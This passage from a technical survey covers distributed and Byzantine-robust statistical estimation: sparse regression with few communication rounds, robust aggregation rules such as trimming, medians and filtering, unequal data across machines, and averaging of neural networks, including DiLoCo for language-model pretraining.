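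Computing Wᵢ takes the most computation. When n is below d, Σ̂ᵢ has no exact inverse, so the machine has to build an approximate one row by row. *Distributed Sparse Linear Regression under Communication Constraints* (2023) does this by fitting a lasso regression of each predictor on all the others. With 100,000 coefficients, each machine solves 100,001 lasso problems instead of one, although it still sends only d numbers.

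Because Wᵢ is approximate, some bias remains. Writing εᵢ for the noise and I for the identity matrix, the error of the corrected estimate is

(1/n) × WᵢXᵢᵀεᵢ + (I − WᵢΣ̂ᵢ)(θ̂ᵢ − θ*).

The first part is random and shrinks when the server averages. In the second, the entries of I − WᵢΣ̂ᵢ are of order √(log d/n), and the absolute errors of the lasso add up to about s√(log d/n). Their product gives a bias of order s log d/n, which averaging doesn't reduce. Lee and colleagues accordingly proved that the largest error in any coefficient of the average is at most of order

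√(log d/N) + s log d/n.

The first term matches the pooled lasso. The second is no larger as long as

m ≤ √(N/(s² log d)),

leaving out constants. Battey, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Estimation and Inference with Statistical Guarantees*, found the same limit independently. For a million observations and ten nonzero coefficients, it is 38 machines if d is 1,000 and 29 if d is 100,000, compared with about 1,000 machines for an ordinary smooth model with few parameters. The total number of coefficients hardly matters, but doubling the number of nonzero ones halves the limit. Hypothesis tests need even fewer machines, because the bias must be small compared with the standard error of a single coefficient. Battey and colleagues require m to be small relative to √N/(s log d), which is 14 and 9 in these two cases.

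The corrected average has almost no zeros, and its many small errors add up. With N = 1,000,000, d = 100,000, uncorrelated predictors and noise of standard deviation 1, each coefficient has a standard error of only 0.001, but the whole vector is about 0.32 from the truth. The server therefore sets every coefficient smaller in magnitude than a cutoff to zero. A cutoff of 0.005 removes nearly all the irrelevant coefficients, and if the ten relevant ones are well above it, the distance falls to about 0.003. The cutoff also removes real effects that are smaller than it. Battey and colleagues also refit the model on the selected predictors alone, which removes the factor of log d from the squared error when every real effect is large enough to detect.

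Lee and colleagues' simulations agree with the theory. When they kept n fixed and added machines, the corrected average was about as accurate as the pooled lasso, while the plain average of lasso estimates was much worse. When they split a fixed N over more machines, the corrected average did well up to a certain number of machines and then deteriorated.

### A penalised surrogate

A few more rounds avoid both the d extra problems and the tight limit on m. Jordan and colleagues add the lasso penalty to their surrogate loss. In each round, machine 1 minimises

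F̃(θ) + λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|).

The penalty lets the method work even when n is below d, because it confines the search to nearly sparse vectors. For normally distributed predictors, the loss is curved in all those directions once n exceeds a multiple of s log d. In each round, machine 1 solves one lasso-type problem and the other machines only compute gradients. The result is sparse without a separate cutoff.

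Starting from machine 1's own lasso estimate, one round gives an error of order

√(s log d/N) + s^(3/2) log d/n.

This matches the pooled rate under the same limit on m as the corrected average. Further rounds relax the limit because each multiplies the remaining error by about s√(log d/n), which is below 1 when n exceeds s² log d, for any number of machines. *Efficient Distributed Learning with Sparsity* (2016), which developed the same idea at the same time, contrasts this requirement with the m × s² log d observations per machine that the corrected average needs.

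With s = 10 and d = 100,000, s² log d is about 1,150. Suppose 100 machines, too many for the corrected average, hold 10,000 observations each. Each round then multiplies the starting error by 0.34, so three rounds bring it below the pooled error, again ignoring constants. The final estimate is still shrunk like a pooled lasso estimate, so confidence intervals also require a bias correction.

### Sending fewer than d numbers

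All these methods send d numbers per machine, even though only s coefficients matter. Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2022), in *Distributed Sparse Normal Means Estimation with Sublinear Communication*, showed that much less communication is enough when the nonzero coordinates are moderately large. Achieving the best worst-case error for a sparse mean still requires communication proportional to d (see the lower bounds in the section on averaging), but that worst case involves very weak signals.

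Let r be the number for which the smallest nonzero coordinate equals √(2r log(d − s)) local standard errors. If r is above 1, a single machine can pick out the nonzero coordinates, because they exceed the largest noise value. If r is below 1/m, even the pooled data are not enough. If r is between 1/m and 1, the machines can vote. Each machine sends only the positions of its coordinates above a high threshold, and the server selects the s positions with the most votes.

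When d = 1,000,000, s = 10 and r = 0.5, the nonzero coordinates are 3.7 local standard errors high. A single machine cannot find them, because about 100 of its noise values are at least as large. Suppose instead that each of 200 machines reports every coordinate above 5.3 standard errors. Each nonzero coordinate passes this threshold on 6% of machines, so about 12 machines report it. Noise produces about 15 reports in total, spread over a million coordinates, so two of them almost never fall on the same one. The server finds all ten nonzero coordinates more than 99% of the time from about 140 reported positions, or some 2,800 bits. Sending all the local means would take 200 million numbers.

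In a second round, the machines send their values for the ten selected coordinates, and the server averages them to reach the pooled accuracy. Over some range, adding machines even reduces the total communication, because the server can raise the threshold. The method requires rough estimates of s and the smallest signal, and the theory covers mean estimation but not regression. Amiraz and colleagues don't know whether voting uses as little communication as possible.

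Voting limits each machine's influence but doesn't prevent collusion. If 20 of the 200 machines all voted for the same ten wrong positions, each of those positions would get 20 votes, and together they would displace nearly all the correct ones.

### Robust gradients with a sparsity penalty

The corrected average and the penalised surrogate both use plain means, so one corrupted machine can ruin them. Zhou and colleagues' robust surrogate method already allows a lasso penalty, but their error bounds don't take advantage of sparsity. Wang, Zhang and Li prove bounds that do. With hₜ again the trimmed mean or median of the machines' gradients, machine 1 minimises

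F₁(θ) − ⟨θ, ∇F₁(θₜ) − hₜ⟩ + λₜ₊₁ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|).

The loss for regression is the pseudo-Huber loss, a smooth version of the Huber loss. For a residual x, it equals (2/a²) × (√(1 + a²x²) − 1).

With trimming and β at least α, they proved that the error after T rounds is at most of order

√(s log d/N) + β√(s log d/n) + √(s log d/n) × (s log d/√n)ᵀ.

The first term is the error of a pooled lasso. The second is the error from corruption. A local gradient can be off by about √(log d/n) in some coordinate, trimming leaves a share β of that error, and s coefficients are affected. This term depends on β rather than α, so trimming too much weakens the guarantee even when no machine is corrupted. The third term is the error of the starting estimate, which shrinks in each round if n is larger than (s log d)². For the median, the corruption term is α√(s/n), and the bound has an extra term √s/n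 from skewness. The bound depends on the dimension d only through log d, whereas Zhou and colleagues' bounds grow at least as fast as √d.

The starting estimate must have at most a multiple of s nonzero coefficients, and its absolute errors must add up to no more than about s√(log d/n). A lasso fit on machine 1 normally meets these conditions if that machine is honest and has good data. The estimates must also stay sparse in later rounds, but the proof that they do assumes that n is at least of order d, which excludes the case the method is meant for. As an alternative, Wang, Zhang and Li suggest keeping only the coefficients that the starting estimate selected. This works only if that estimate finds all the relevant ones, and in the simulation with 200 observations it missed one about half the time.

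### Support vector machines and a missing term

The same method can train a sparse support vector machine, which classifies points into two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Its hinge loss, the larger of 0 and 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩, has a kink that makes the surrogate less accurate. The bound after one round therefore has the same first two terms as before and a third term of order s^(3/2) log d/n^(3/4).

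Wang, Zhang and Li state that, with several rounds, the error reaches the full-sample rate √(s log d/N) if n is at least of order both s² log d and N^(2/3). This bound omits the corruption term β√(s log d/n), which extra rounds cannot remove. Their multi-round bound for quantile regression, which has a closely related proof, includes such a term.

The lower bound of order α/√n confirms that the omission matters. Yin and colleagues proved it for a normal mean, but the argument also applies to ordinary classification models, because corrupted machines can make two nearby parameter values indistinguishable. For fixed s and d, the full-sample rate is of order 1/√N, so the lower bound allows it only if α is at most of order 1/√m. In the upper bound with β = α, the corruption term is α√m times the sampling term. At 20% corruption, this ratio is 0.9 with 20 machines, 2 with 100 and 20 with 10,000.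 The simulations with support vector machines used at most 20 machines, too few to reveal the problem.

### Simulations

The table gives average errors of the whole coefficient vector from Wang, Zhang and Li's regression simulations, where ten of the 500 coefficients are nonzero. SLARD is an earlier robust sparse method by Tu, Liu and Mao (2023). In the corrupted runs, 20% of the machines reversed the sign of their gradient.

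| Loss and noise | Corrupted | n | m | Pooled | Machine 1 alone | Trimmed mean | Median | SLARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-Huber, normal | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Pseudo-Huber, Cauchy | 0 | 500 | 20 | 0.18 | 4.89 | 0.22 | 0.28 | diverged |
| Quantile, normal | 20% | 300 | 25 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Quantile, heavy-tailed | 20% | 200 | 100 | 0.12 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.02 | diverged in 3% of runs |
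| Quantile, heavy-tailed | 20% | 500 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

In the first two rows, the corrected average of Lee and colleagues had errors of 0.21 and 0.42, so the iterative methods did at least as well. But β was set equal to α in all these runs, so the "trimmed mean" in those rows is the ordinary mean. Its lead over the median shows how much accuracy the more robust method loses when no machines are corrupted.

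With corruption, the trimmed mean and the median were always more accurate than machine 1 alone. SLARD was far more accurate still when it converged, with less than half the error in the last row. However, with 200 observations per machine and heavy-tailed noise, it diverged in 2% to 40% of runs, depending on m and d.

The method converged within five to ten rounds, although the theory doesn't cover these cases. With s = 10 and d = 500, (s log d)² is about 3,900, far more than the number of observations on each machine. However, Wang, Zhang and Li tried only mild attacks: reversed gradients, random vectors and zeros. None of these pushes the estimate steadily in one direction near the solution.

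Support vector machines trained across 20 machines by averaging gradients classified 92.9% of test cases correctly when no machine was corrupted. When 20% of the machines reversed their gradients, accuracy with averaging fell to 50.1%, no better than guessing, while accuracy with both robust rules stayed at about 92.8%. The methods were also stable on data from 2,344 house sales, where each of 20 machines had about 117 sales to estimate 244 coefficients.

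### More than two classes

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* extends the method to K classes. Softmax regression gives every class except a reference class its own coefficient vector θₖ, and the probability of class k is proportional to exp(⟨θₖ, x⟩). With trimming, the error is at most of order

K^(5/2) × [√(s log(Kd)/N) + (2β + α)/(1 − 2β) × √(s log(Kd)/n)].

This bound keeps the corruption term, and the paper states that the full-sample rate holds when α is of order 1/√m. Heavier trimming increases the factor in front of the corruption term, which loosens the bound. With β = α, the factor is 0.38 at 10% corruption, 1 at 20% and 2.25 at 30%.

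The paper also gives conditions under which the method selects the right coefficients, which a small overall error doesn't guarantee. The irrelevant predictors must not be too strongly related to the relevant ones, and every nonzero coefficient must exceed a minimum size. Corruption raises that minimum. With 100 machines and α = β = 0.1, the minimum given by the formula is about three times as large as with no corruption and no trimming.

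The error bound requires n to be at least of order m × K¹² × s⁴ × (log d)⁶ × log(Kd). For three classes, 126 predictors and ten machines, that is more than 10¹¹ observations per machine even if s is 1, ignoring constants. One step of the proof also requires n to exceed the order of d. The theorem is therefore a guide to how the error depends on α and m, but it does not give a practical sample size.

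A test on the game Connect-4 has exactly those dimensions, with 67,557 board positions split over ten machines. With 20% of the machines corrupted, averaging the gradients predicted the outcome correctly for 26.8% of test positions. Machine 1 alone reached 66.8%, and both robust rules reached 75.1%. The pooled fit was slightly lower than the robust rules at 74.5%, probably because of its penalty or solver, since corrupted machines add no information. Each machine had thousands of positions for its 126 predictors, so the test is evidence for the robust rules, but not for using them when d exceeds n.

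## Unequal data, high dimension and an unknown number of corrupted machines

Most guarantees for robust rules assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. Many also weaken as the number of parameters d grows, and some require an upper limit on α, the share of corrupted machines. All three problems can easily occur at once in a network of hospitals or phones.

### When honest machines disagree

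Suppose 100 honest hospitals hold 10,000 observations each, with a standard deviation of 1. The true mean is 0 at 60 hospitals and 1 at the other 40, so the average over hospitals is 0.4, and the plain mean of their reports is very close to it. The median is about 0.01, because the middle reports come from the larger group. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 discards ten hospitals from each group and gives about 0.375, while β = 0.4 discards the entire minority and gives about 0. More observations per hospital don't bring the median or the trimmed means closer to 0.4, because they only make the reports within each group more alike.

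Corrupted machines can exploit such differences without sending anything unusual. Suppose there are 45 honest hospitals in each group, and ten corrupted machines copy a hospital from the group with mean 1. The honest average is 0.5, but the median is now about 0.99. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 gives 0.56. The plain mean, which has no protection against corruption, gives 0.55 and is the closest of the three. A server could spot exact duplicates, but a little added noise would disguise them.

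Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested both situations on handwritten digits, with different digits on different machines. In the test without corruption, some digits were also much rarer than others. In the other test, 5 of 25 machines copied an honest one. They tried a remedy called bucketing, in which the server groups the messages at random, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The groups in these tests were pairs. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

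| Rule | None corrupted | None corrupted, in pairs | 20% copying | 20% copying, in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Without corruption, the median reached 97.7% when every machine held a random mix of digits, so the drop to 80.4% came from the unequal data.

Pairing works because a pair often contains one machine from each group. In the example with 45 hospitals in each group and ten copies, about half the pairs have an average of 0.5, and the median of all the pair averages is also 0.5. But a corrupted machine can spoil its whole pair, so ten corrupted machines out of 100 may become ten corrupted pairs out of 50. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky draw may also leave the pair averages as different from each other as the original messages were.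 It replaces each message with the average of its nearest neighbours. This avoids the random draw, and it estimated the honest average more accurately in the paper's experiments. In the example, averaging over the nearest 90 messages moves the median to 0.61, which is better than 0.99 but worse than the 0.5 from pairing.

### An error that more observations cannot reduce

No rule can remove this problem entirely, because a server cannot distinguish an honest machine with unusual data from a corrupted one. Suppose 90 hospitals report 0 and ten report 3.33. If all are honest, their average is 0.333. If the ten are corrupted, the average of the honest hospitals is 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.167 in one of them.

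Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. Let ζ² be the mean squared distance between the honest machines' gradients and their average. Every method has an excess loss of at least order αζ²/μ for some losses with smallest curvature μ. For quadratic losses, this corresponds to a distance of order √α × ζ/μ from the right answer. When the target is a mean, ζ is the standard deviation of the hospitals' true means. In the example, ζ is 1 if all the hospitals are honest.

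Neither n nor m appears in this bound. With equal data and α = 0.1, the unavoidable error in the standard example was 0.0014, and it shrinks as n grows. If the hospital example is scaled down so that the true means have a standard deviation of 0.01, the size of one local standard error, the unavoidable error is 0.0017. The bound doesn't apply if the honest machines' gradients are all equal at the solution, as they can be in neural networks large enough to fit every machine's data.

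The error can be arbitrarily large if nothing limits the differences between honest machines. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove this with three sites that report −a, 0 and a, one of which is corrupted. The honest average is −a/2 if the third site is corrupted and a/2 if the first one is. The reports are the same in both cases, so even with perfect local estimates, every method is off by at least a/2 in one of them, and a can be any size.

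### Shared effects and local differences

A more attainable target is a set of parameters that all honest machines share. Hospitals may differ in how common a disease is, for example, while a drug has the same effect everywhere. Duan, Ning and Chen (2019), in *Heterogeneity-Aware and Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, extend the surrogate likelihood to this case:

1. Each hospital fits the shared and local parameters to its own data and sends both. Machine 1 averages the shared ones and broadcasts the result.
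2. Each hospital returns its gradient for the shared parameters, minus the part that its gradient for the local parameters accounts for. Small errors in the local parameters then have almost no effect.
3. Machine 1 supplies the curvature, after reweighting its own patients to resemble those of each other hospital in turn. If 10% of its patients have a disease and 20% do elsewhere, each patient with the disease counts twice and each of the others 0.89 times.
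4. Machine 1 solves for the shared parameters and can repeat the procedure from there.

The machines send on the order of md values per round, as with the original surrogate. If m grows more slowly than n, the estimate reaches the smallest possible large-sample variance, which plain averaging does not. But the theory assumes that no machine is corrupted. A corrupted hospital could distort the result through both its gradient and the local parameters it reports, which machine 1 uses to compute the weights.

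Wu and Shi also allow for corruption. They use composite quantile regression, which fits several quantiles of the outcome at once, with the same slopes but separate intercepts, and copes well with heavy-tailed noise. In their model, uncorrupted sites share the slopes but can differ in their intercepts, noise and predictors.

These differences can cause errors even though every machine has the same target. Suppose the current estimate is 0.1 too high and two honest machines have curvatures of 1 and 3, so their losses have slopes of 0.1 and 0.3. If a third, corrupted machine reports any slope between these two, trimming one value from each end removes both honest reports and keeps the corrupted one. Wu and Shi therefore have each machine divide its slope by its own curvature and send the resulting parameter estimate. Both honest machines now send nearly the correct value, so any corrupted value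 between them is also nearly correct. The server takes the trimmed mean of each coefficient and sets small results to zero.

Under their conditions, the largest error in any coefficient is at most of order

h² + √(log d/N) + α√(log(dm)/n),

where h is the width over which they smooth the loss. The corruption term shrinks with n again, because the slopes are common to all honest sites. The conditions include honest sites of similar size, a known upper limit on α and β no smaller than that limit. The most demanding condition is that every honest machine can invert its curvature matrix accurately throughout the search, which the theorem assumes.

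In simulations with 20 machines, 90 observations on each and 30 predictors, 20% of the machines sent reversed and enlarged messages. With the most unequal data, the method using scaled slopes had an average error of 0.19, compared with 0.40 for the median of local estimates and 0.69 for a trimmed mean of unscaled slopes. The benefit was much smaller in a fairer comparison that changed only the scaling. Taking unscaled steps four times as long gave an error of 0.176, compared with 0.183 for dividing by the local curvature.

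Wu and Shi also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 24 months of data, treating each month as a site. With four sites corrupted, their method had a mean absolute error of 0.56 on a log scale, compared with 0.79 for the median of local estimates and 0.51 for a fit to the pooled honest data. The plain average had an error of 0.78 even without corruption, so a better fit, not robustness, accounts for much of the advantage.

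### Machines with different amounts of data

When machines hold different amounts of data, the server normally gives more weight to those with more data. But the server usually cannot check the sizes they report, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) observes. A robust rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. If 90 honest machines hold 10,000 observations each and ten corrupted machines claim 100,000 each, the corrupted machines have more than half the total weight and can move a weighted median any distance.

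If the reported sizes are correct, unequal sizes need not reduce accuracy much. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, combine gradients by minimising a Huber loss of their distances from the centre, weighted by size. Machine i, with nᵢ observations, has the threshold

Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√nᵢ.

Machines with more observations get lower thresholds because their gradients, if honest, should be close to the others. For small α, the guaranteed error has the same order as with equal sizes, if α now stands for the larger of the corrupted machines' share of the machines and their share of the observations. Machine i's influence on the result is at most nᵢTᵢ, so claiming a hundred times as many observations still raises its maximum influence at least tenfold.

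A simple precaution is to cap every reported size at the median. At least half the machines then have the maximum weight, so the corrupted machines' share of the total weight is at most twice their share of the machines. For example, ten corrupted machines out of 100 have at most 20% of the weight. The cap reduces precision somewhat when a few honest machines hold most of the data. In that case, the server can check the largest claims against other records, such as a hospital's published patient numbers.

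### The cost of many parameters

Under coordinate-wise rules, the error from corrupted machines grows like √d. With d = 10,000 independent coordinates in the standard example, ten very high reports out of 100 shift the median by a distance of 0.0014 × √10,000 = 0.14. The pooled estimate's random error is √(d/N) = 0.1. With 10,000 machines, a tenth of them still corrupted, the random error falls to 0.01 but the shift remains 0.14.

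The corruption term in the lower bound is α/√n for any dimension d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares this bound with guarantees for three rules. The table gives the values of the corruption terms for α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rule | Corruption term | d = 1 | d = 10,000 |
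| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | α√d/√n | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | αd/√n | 0.001 | 10 |
| Filtering | √α/√n | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Lower bound | α/√n | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The bound for the trimmed mean is far above the actual shift here, which is about 0.21 with β = 0.1. Filtering has a smaller corruption term than the median once d exceeds about 1/α, which is 10 parameters at 10% corruption and 100 at 1%.

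### Filtering

Filtering relies on corrupted machines having to push in a common direction to do much harm. Suppose the true mean is 0 and ten corrupted machines report 0.01, one local standard error, in each of 10,000 coordinates. No single coordinate looks suspicious. Each message has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, the same as a typical honest message, so its distance from the centre isn't suspicious either. But unlike honest messages, these ten all point in the same direction. Along that direction they are 1 away from the true mean, whereas honest messages have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

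The version that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, describe starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean of the messages and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold ξ, stop and return the weighted mean.
3. Otherwise, score each message by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
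4. Multiply each weight by 1 minus the message's score divided by the highest score. This removes the worst message completely and barely affects those near the mean.

In the example, the largest variance in any direction is about 0.09. Along that direction, the ten corrupted messages are 0.9 from the mean and the honest ones about 0.1, so the first pass removes all ten and reduces the honest weights by only about 1%. The largest variance among the 90 honest messages is about 0.013, so with ξ = 0.02 the filter stops after that pass. The typical error is 0.105, compared with 0.19 for the median.

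A short calculation explains the guarantee. If a share α of the messages lies at a distance D from the honest mean in some direction, they move the overall mean by αD and add α(1 − α)D² to the variance. When the filter stops, this added variance is at most ξ, so the shift is at most

√(αξ/(1 − α)).

When ξ is of order 1/n, this is of order √α/√n. In the example, it is at most 0.05, whatever corrupted messages remain. If the ten machines each shifted their messages in a different direction, the filter might keep them all, but they would move the mean by only about 0.03.

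In *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, Su and Xu (2018) filter the gradients in every round and prove that the error falls to order √α/√n + √(d/N) in about log N rounds, even if the set of corrupted machines changes between rounds. The server must know an upper limit on α, and the machines must hold equal amounts of data. According to the 2019 paper by Yin and colleagues, d must also be at most of order √N, which is 1,000 for a million observations. Their own version avoids this condition but needs gradients with lighter tails and α no larger than 1/4.

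Zhu and colleagues assume only that the gradients have limited variance in every direction. Under this weaker assumption, the best possible corruption term is √α/√n. Filtering achieves this up to logarithmic factors, while the median and trimmed mean are worse by a factor of √d. The theory is less useful for setting ξ. With 100 machines and 10,000 parameters, their theorem would set ξ above 2.5, so the filter in the example would stop immediately and return the plain mean.

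Filtering also takes much more computation. Zhu and colleagues put the server's work at about md operations for the median and αm²d³ for filtering, or 10⁶ and 10¹⁵ in the example. When m is smaller than d, the server can find the main direction from the m × m matrix of inner products between messages, which takes about m²d = 10⁸ operations per pass. The server can also split the parameters into K blocks and filter each separately, though this may raise the corruption error by a factor of √K.

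Zhu and colleagues used blocks of 1,000 parameters in experiments on images of digits and clothing. With 20 of 100 machines corrupted, filtering worked well against all the attacks they tried, while the median and the trimmed mean each failed against at least one. However, they distributed the data randomly among the machines. If honest machines form two groups, the variance is large along the direction between the groups, and a filter may remove the smaller group.

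### How much to trim

If α is unknown, the server can easily trim too little or too much. The table shows the effect of each mistake for one parameter in the standard example, with equally distributed honest data.

| Rule | Extra variance, all honest | Shift, 5 very high reports | Shift, 10 | Shift, 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.05 | 3% | 0.0011 | unlimited | unlimited |
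| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 6% | 0.0009 | 0.0021 | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 14% | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0042 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.3 | 25% | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 |
| Median | 57% | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

Trimming too little is far more dangerous than trimming too much. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the standard error by only about 4% and doubles the number of corrupted machines the rule can tolerate. Setting β well above the expected share of corruption therefore makes sense, unless the honest machines differ, in which case heavier trimming can add bias. In the example with 60 and 40 honest hospitals, where the true average is 0.4, the trimmed mean is 0.33 with β = 0.2 and 0.25 with β = 0.3.

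The median has no parameter to tune, but skewness gives it a bias of order 1/n, so a trimmed mean with a generous β is usually better when many machines each hold little data. Zhao and colleagues' Huber rule is another option, because its threshold depends on n and d but not on α when the machines hold equal amounts of data.

Another approach is to find and remove the corrupted machines, however many there are. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this in networks without a central server. Each machine splits some of its data in half and sends a gradient computed from each half. If a machine's data are bad, both gradients tend to be off in the same direction, whereas chance errors in the two halves are unrelated. The method uses this difference to limit the expected proportion of honest machines among those it removes.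 It assumes that the data on all honest machines come from the same distribution. It also checks each machine only once, so a hostile machine could behave well during the check and send false messages later.

### Checks on real data

Without corruption, the mean and median of the reports should nearly agree. If the reports are normally distributed, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.76 × s/√m, where s is the local standard error. That is 0.0008 in the standard example, so a difference above 0.0015 is suspicious. Skewness in the data adds about σ × skewness/(6n) to the expected difference.

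The server can also check whether the reports are more spread out than their standard errors imply. It divides each report's distance from the mean by its standard error s and sums the squares. With 100 honest machines, the sum should be about 99, with a standard deviation of 14. If the sum is much larger, a plot of the reports' distances from the median shows which machines are responsible.

| Ten of 100 machines send | Mean minus median | Sum of squares | Reports beyond 1.96 standard errors |
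| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct estimates | 0 | 99 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 0.0016 | 170 | 15 |
| The subtle messages behind the lower bound | 0 | 111 | 6 |

The checks detect the ten reports of 0.03, though the difference between mean and median is barely large enough. However, ten honest hospitals with a true mean of 0.03 would produce nearly the same figures. Someone has to examine how the hospitals collect their data to tell these cases apart.

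Varying β can also help show why reports disagree. If ten machines report 1,000, the trimmed mean falls from 56 at β = 0.05 to 0.002 at β = 0.1 and then hardly changes. Such a sudden drop suggests a few wildly wrong reports, and the β at which the trimmed mean levels off indicates how many. With the 60 and 40 honest hospitals, the trimmed mean falls steadily as β increases, which suggests real differences between sites.

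Plots of each message's distance from the centre are less informative when there are many parameters. With 10,000 independent coordinates, honest messages all lie about 100 local standard errors from the centre, give or take one. The server should also plot the messages along the directions in which they vary most, which are the directions filtering uses.

Trusted held-out data provide an independent test, but they can miss small errors. For example, 10,000 trusted observations estimate a single parameter with a standard error of 0.01, which is too large to detect an error of 0.0014. Held-out data are more useful in high dimension because small errors add up across coordinates. In the filtering example, the held-out observations' average squared distance to the filtered estimate is 0.026 less than to the median, with a standard error of about 0.003. The held-out data should include every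 group of interest, or the test will favour a rule that ignores minorities.

### What a careful adversary can hide

The subtle messages in the table pass every check, even though they move both the mean and the median by 0.0014. The mean and the median agree because the messages shift the whole distribution of reports while keeping it symmetric. With 10,000 machines, the spread would be 12% too large, well beyond the chance variation of about 1.4%. But the server still couldn't determine whether the true mean was above or below its estimate, and slightly unequal data on honest machines would cause the same excess.

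When honest machines differ, an adversary can avoid detection by imitating an unusual but honest machine. The larger the differences between honest machines, the further it can move the result undetected. It can also pass the checks in early rounds and change its messages later, so a server that uses several rounds should repeat the checks in each one.

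## Averaging neural networks trained on separate machines

Most of the theory so far concerns losses with a single minimum, but the loss of a neural network has many. If the machines compute gradients at the same parameter value, the gradients still average to the pooled gradient, and taking their median or trimmed mean instead still limits the influence of corrupted machines. But if each machine finds a minimum separately, the average of those minima may not be near any minimum.

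### Why the average of two good networks can be bad

Averaging the weights of two accurate networks can produce a network that predicts badly. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, which output max(0, w₁x) and max(0, w₂x), and its prediction is their sum. If the correct answer is always |x|, a network with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1) predicts it exactly. A network with the same two units in the opposite order has weights (−1, 1) and also predicts it exactly. The average of their weights is (0, 0), and a network with those weights predicts 0 for every input.

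At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the network predicts |1 − 2t| × |x|. If x is standard normal, the mean squared error is (1 − |1 − 2t|)². It is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 in the middle. A and B lie in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them.

If many machines start from random weights, about half of those that find a perfect solution end at A and half at B, so their average is close to (0, 0) no matter how many observations each machine has. In ordinary smooth models, by contrast, the bias of averaging shrinks like 1/n. Taking the median doesn't solve the problem in general. With two hidden units it would pick the more common order, but ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, and none is likely to have a majority.

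Confidence intervals for the weights also fail. In a network that multiplies each unit's output by a second weight, doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the network's output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along a curve, so the Hessian V has no inverse and the covariance formula V⁻¹SV⁻¹ cannot be computed.

### A shared start and repeated averaging

In the example, a machine that starts at (0.1, −0.1) and follows the gradient ends at A, while one that starts at (−0.1, 0.1) ends at B. Machines that start from the same point and don't move too far are likely to stay in the same valley, where averaging works much as it does for a convex loss.

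In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged their parameters. The averaged network had a much higher loss than either original when the two had different random starting points, but a clearly lower loss than either when they shared the same one.

The same paper introduced federated averaging. In each round, the server broadcasts the current parameters, each machine takes several gradient steps on its own data, and the server averages the results. With one local step per round, this is gradient descent. With very many local steps, each machine reaches a minimum of its own loss, and a single round amounts to one-shot averaging from a shared starting point.

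The number of local steps affects the answer even when the loss is convex. Suppose two machines have quadratic losses with curvatures 1 and 3 and minima at 0 and 1, so the pooled minimum is 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, repeated averaging converges to 0.75 with one local step per round, 0.60 with ten and 0.50 with a hundred. The gap from the pooled minimum is much smaller when all machines draw their data from the same distribution. Some methods correct the local steps for differences between machines. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) presents one called ProxSkip and proves that, for convex losses, local steps can reduce the number of rounds.

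### DiLoCo and language models

DiLoCo applies repeated averaging to pretraining language models. Each "machine" is a group of chips with its own copy of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the algorithm. Every H steps, each group subtracts its own parameters from the last shared parameters. The server averages these differences and uses the average as a gradient to take one larger step.

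A step of size 1 would give the plain average. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which adds a fading share of earlier updates to each new one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models on several passes over the same data. In that study, DiLoCo consistently beat plain averaging with 32 local steps per round, but it didn't consistently improve on ordinary training.

Averaging less often reduces communication but tends to make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured both effects on a small language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

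| Method | Gigabytes, 2 machines | Perplexity | Gigabytes, 4 machines | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients at every step | 200,000 | 34.13 | 300,000 | 34.12 |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 94 | 35.35 | 141 | 33.33 |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 23.6 | 36.37 | 35.5 | 35.99 |
| The paper's own method, every 128 steps | 6.7 | 35.48 | 16.8 | 35.48 |

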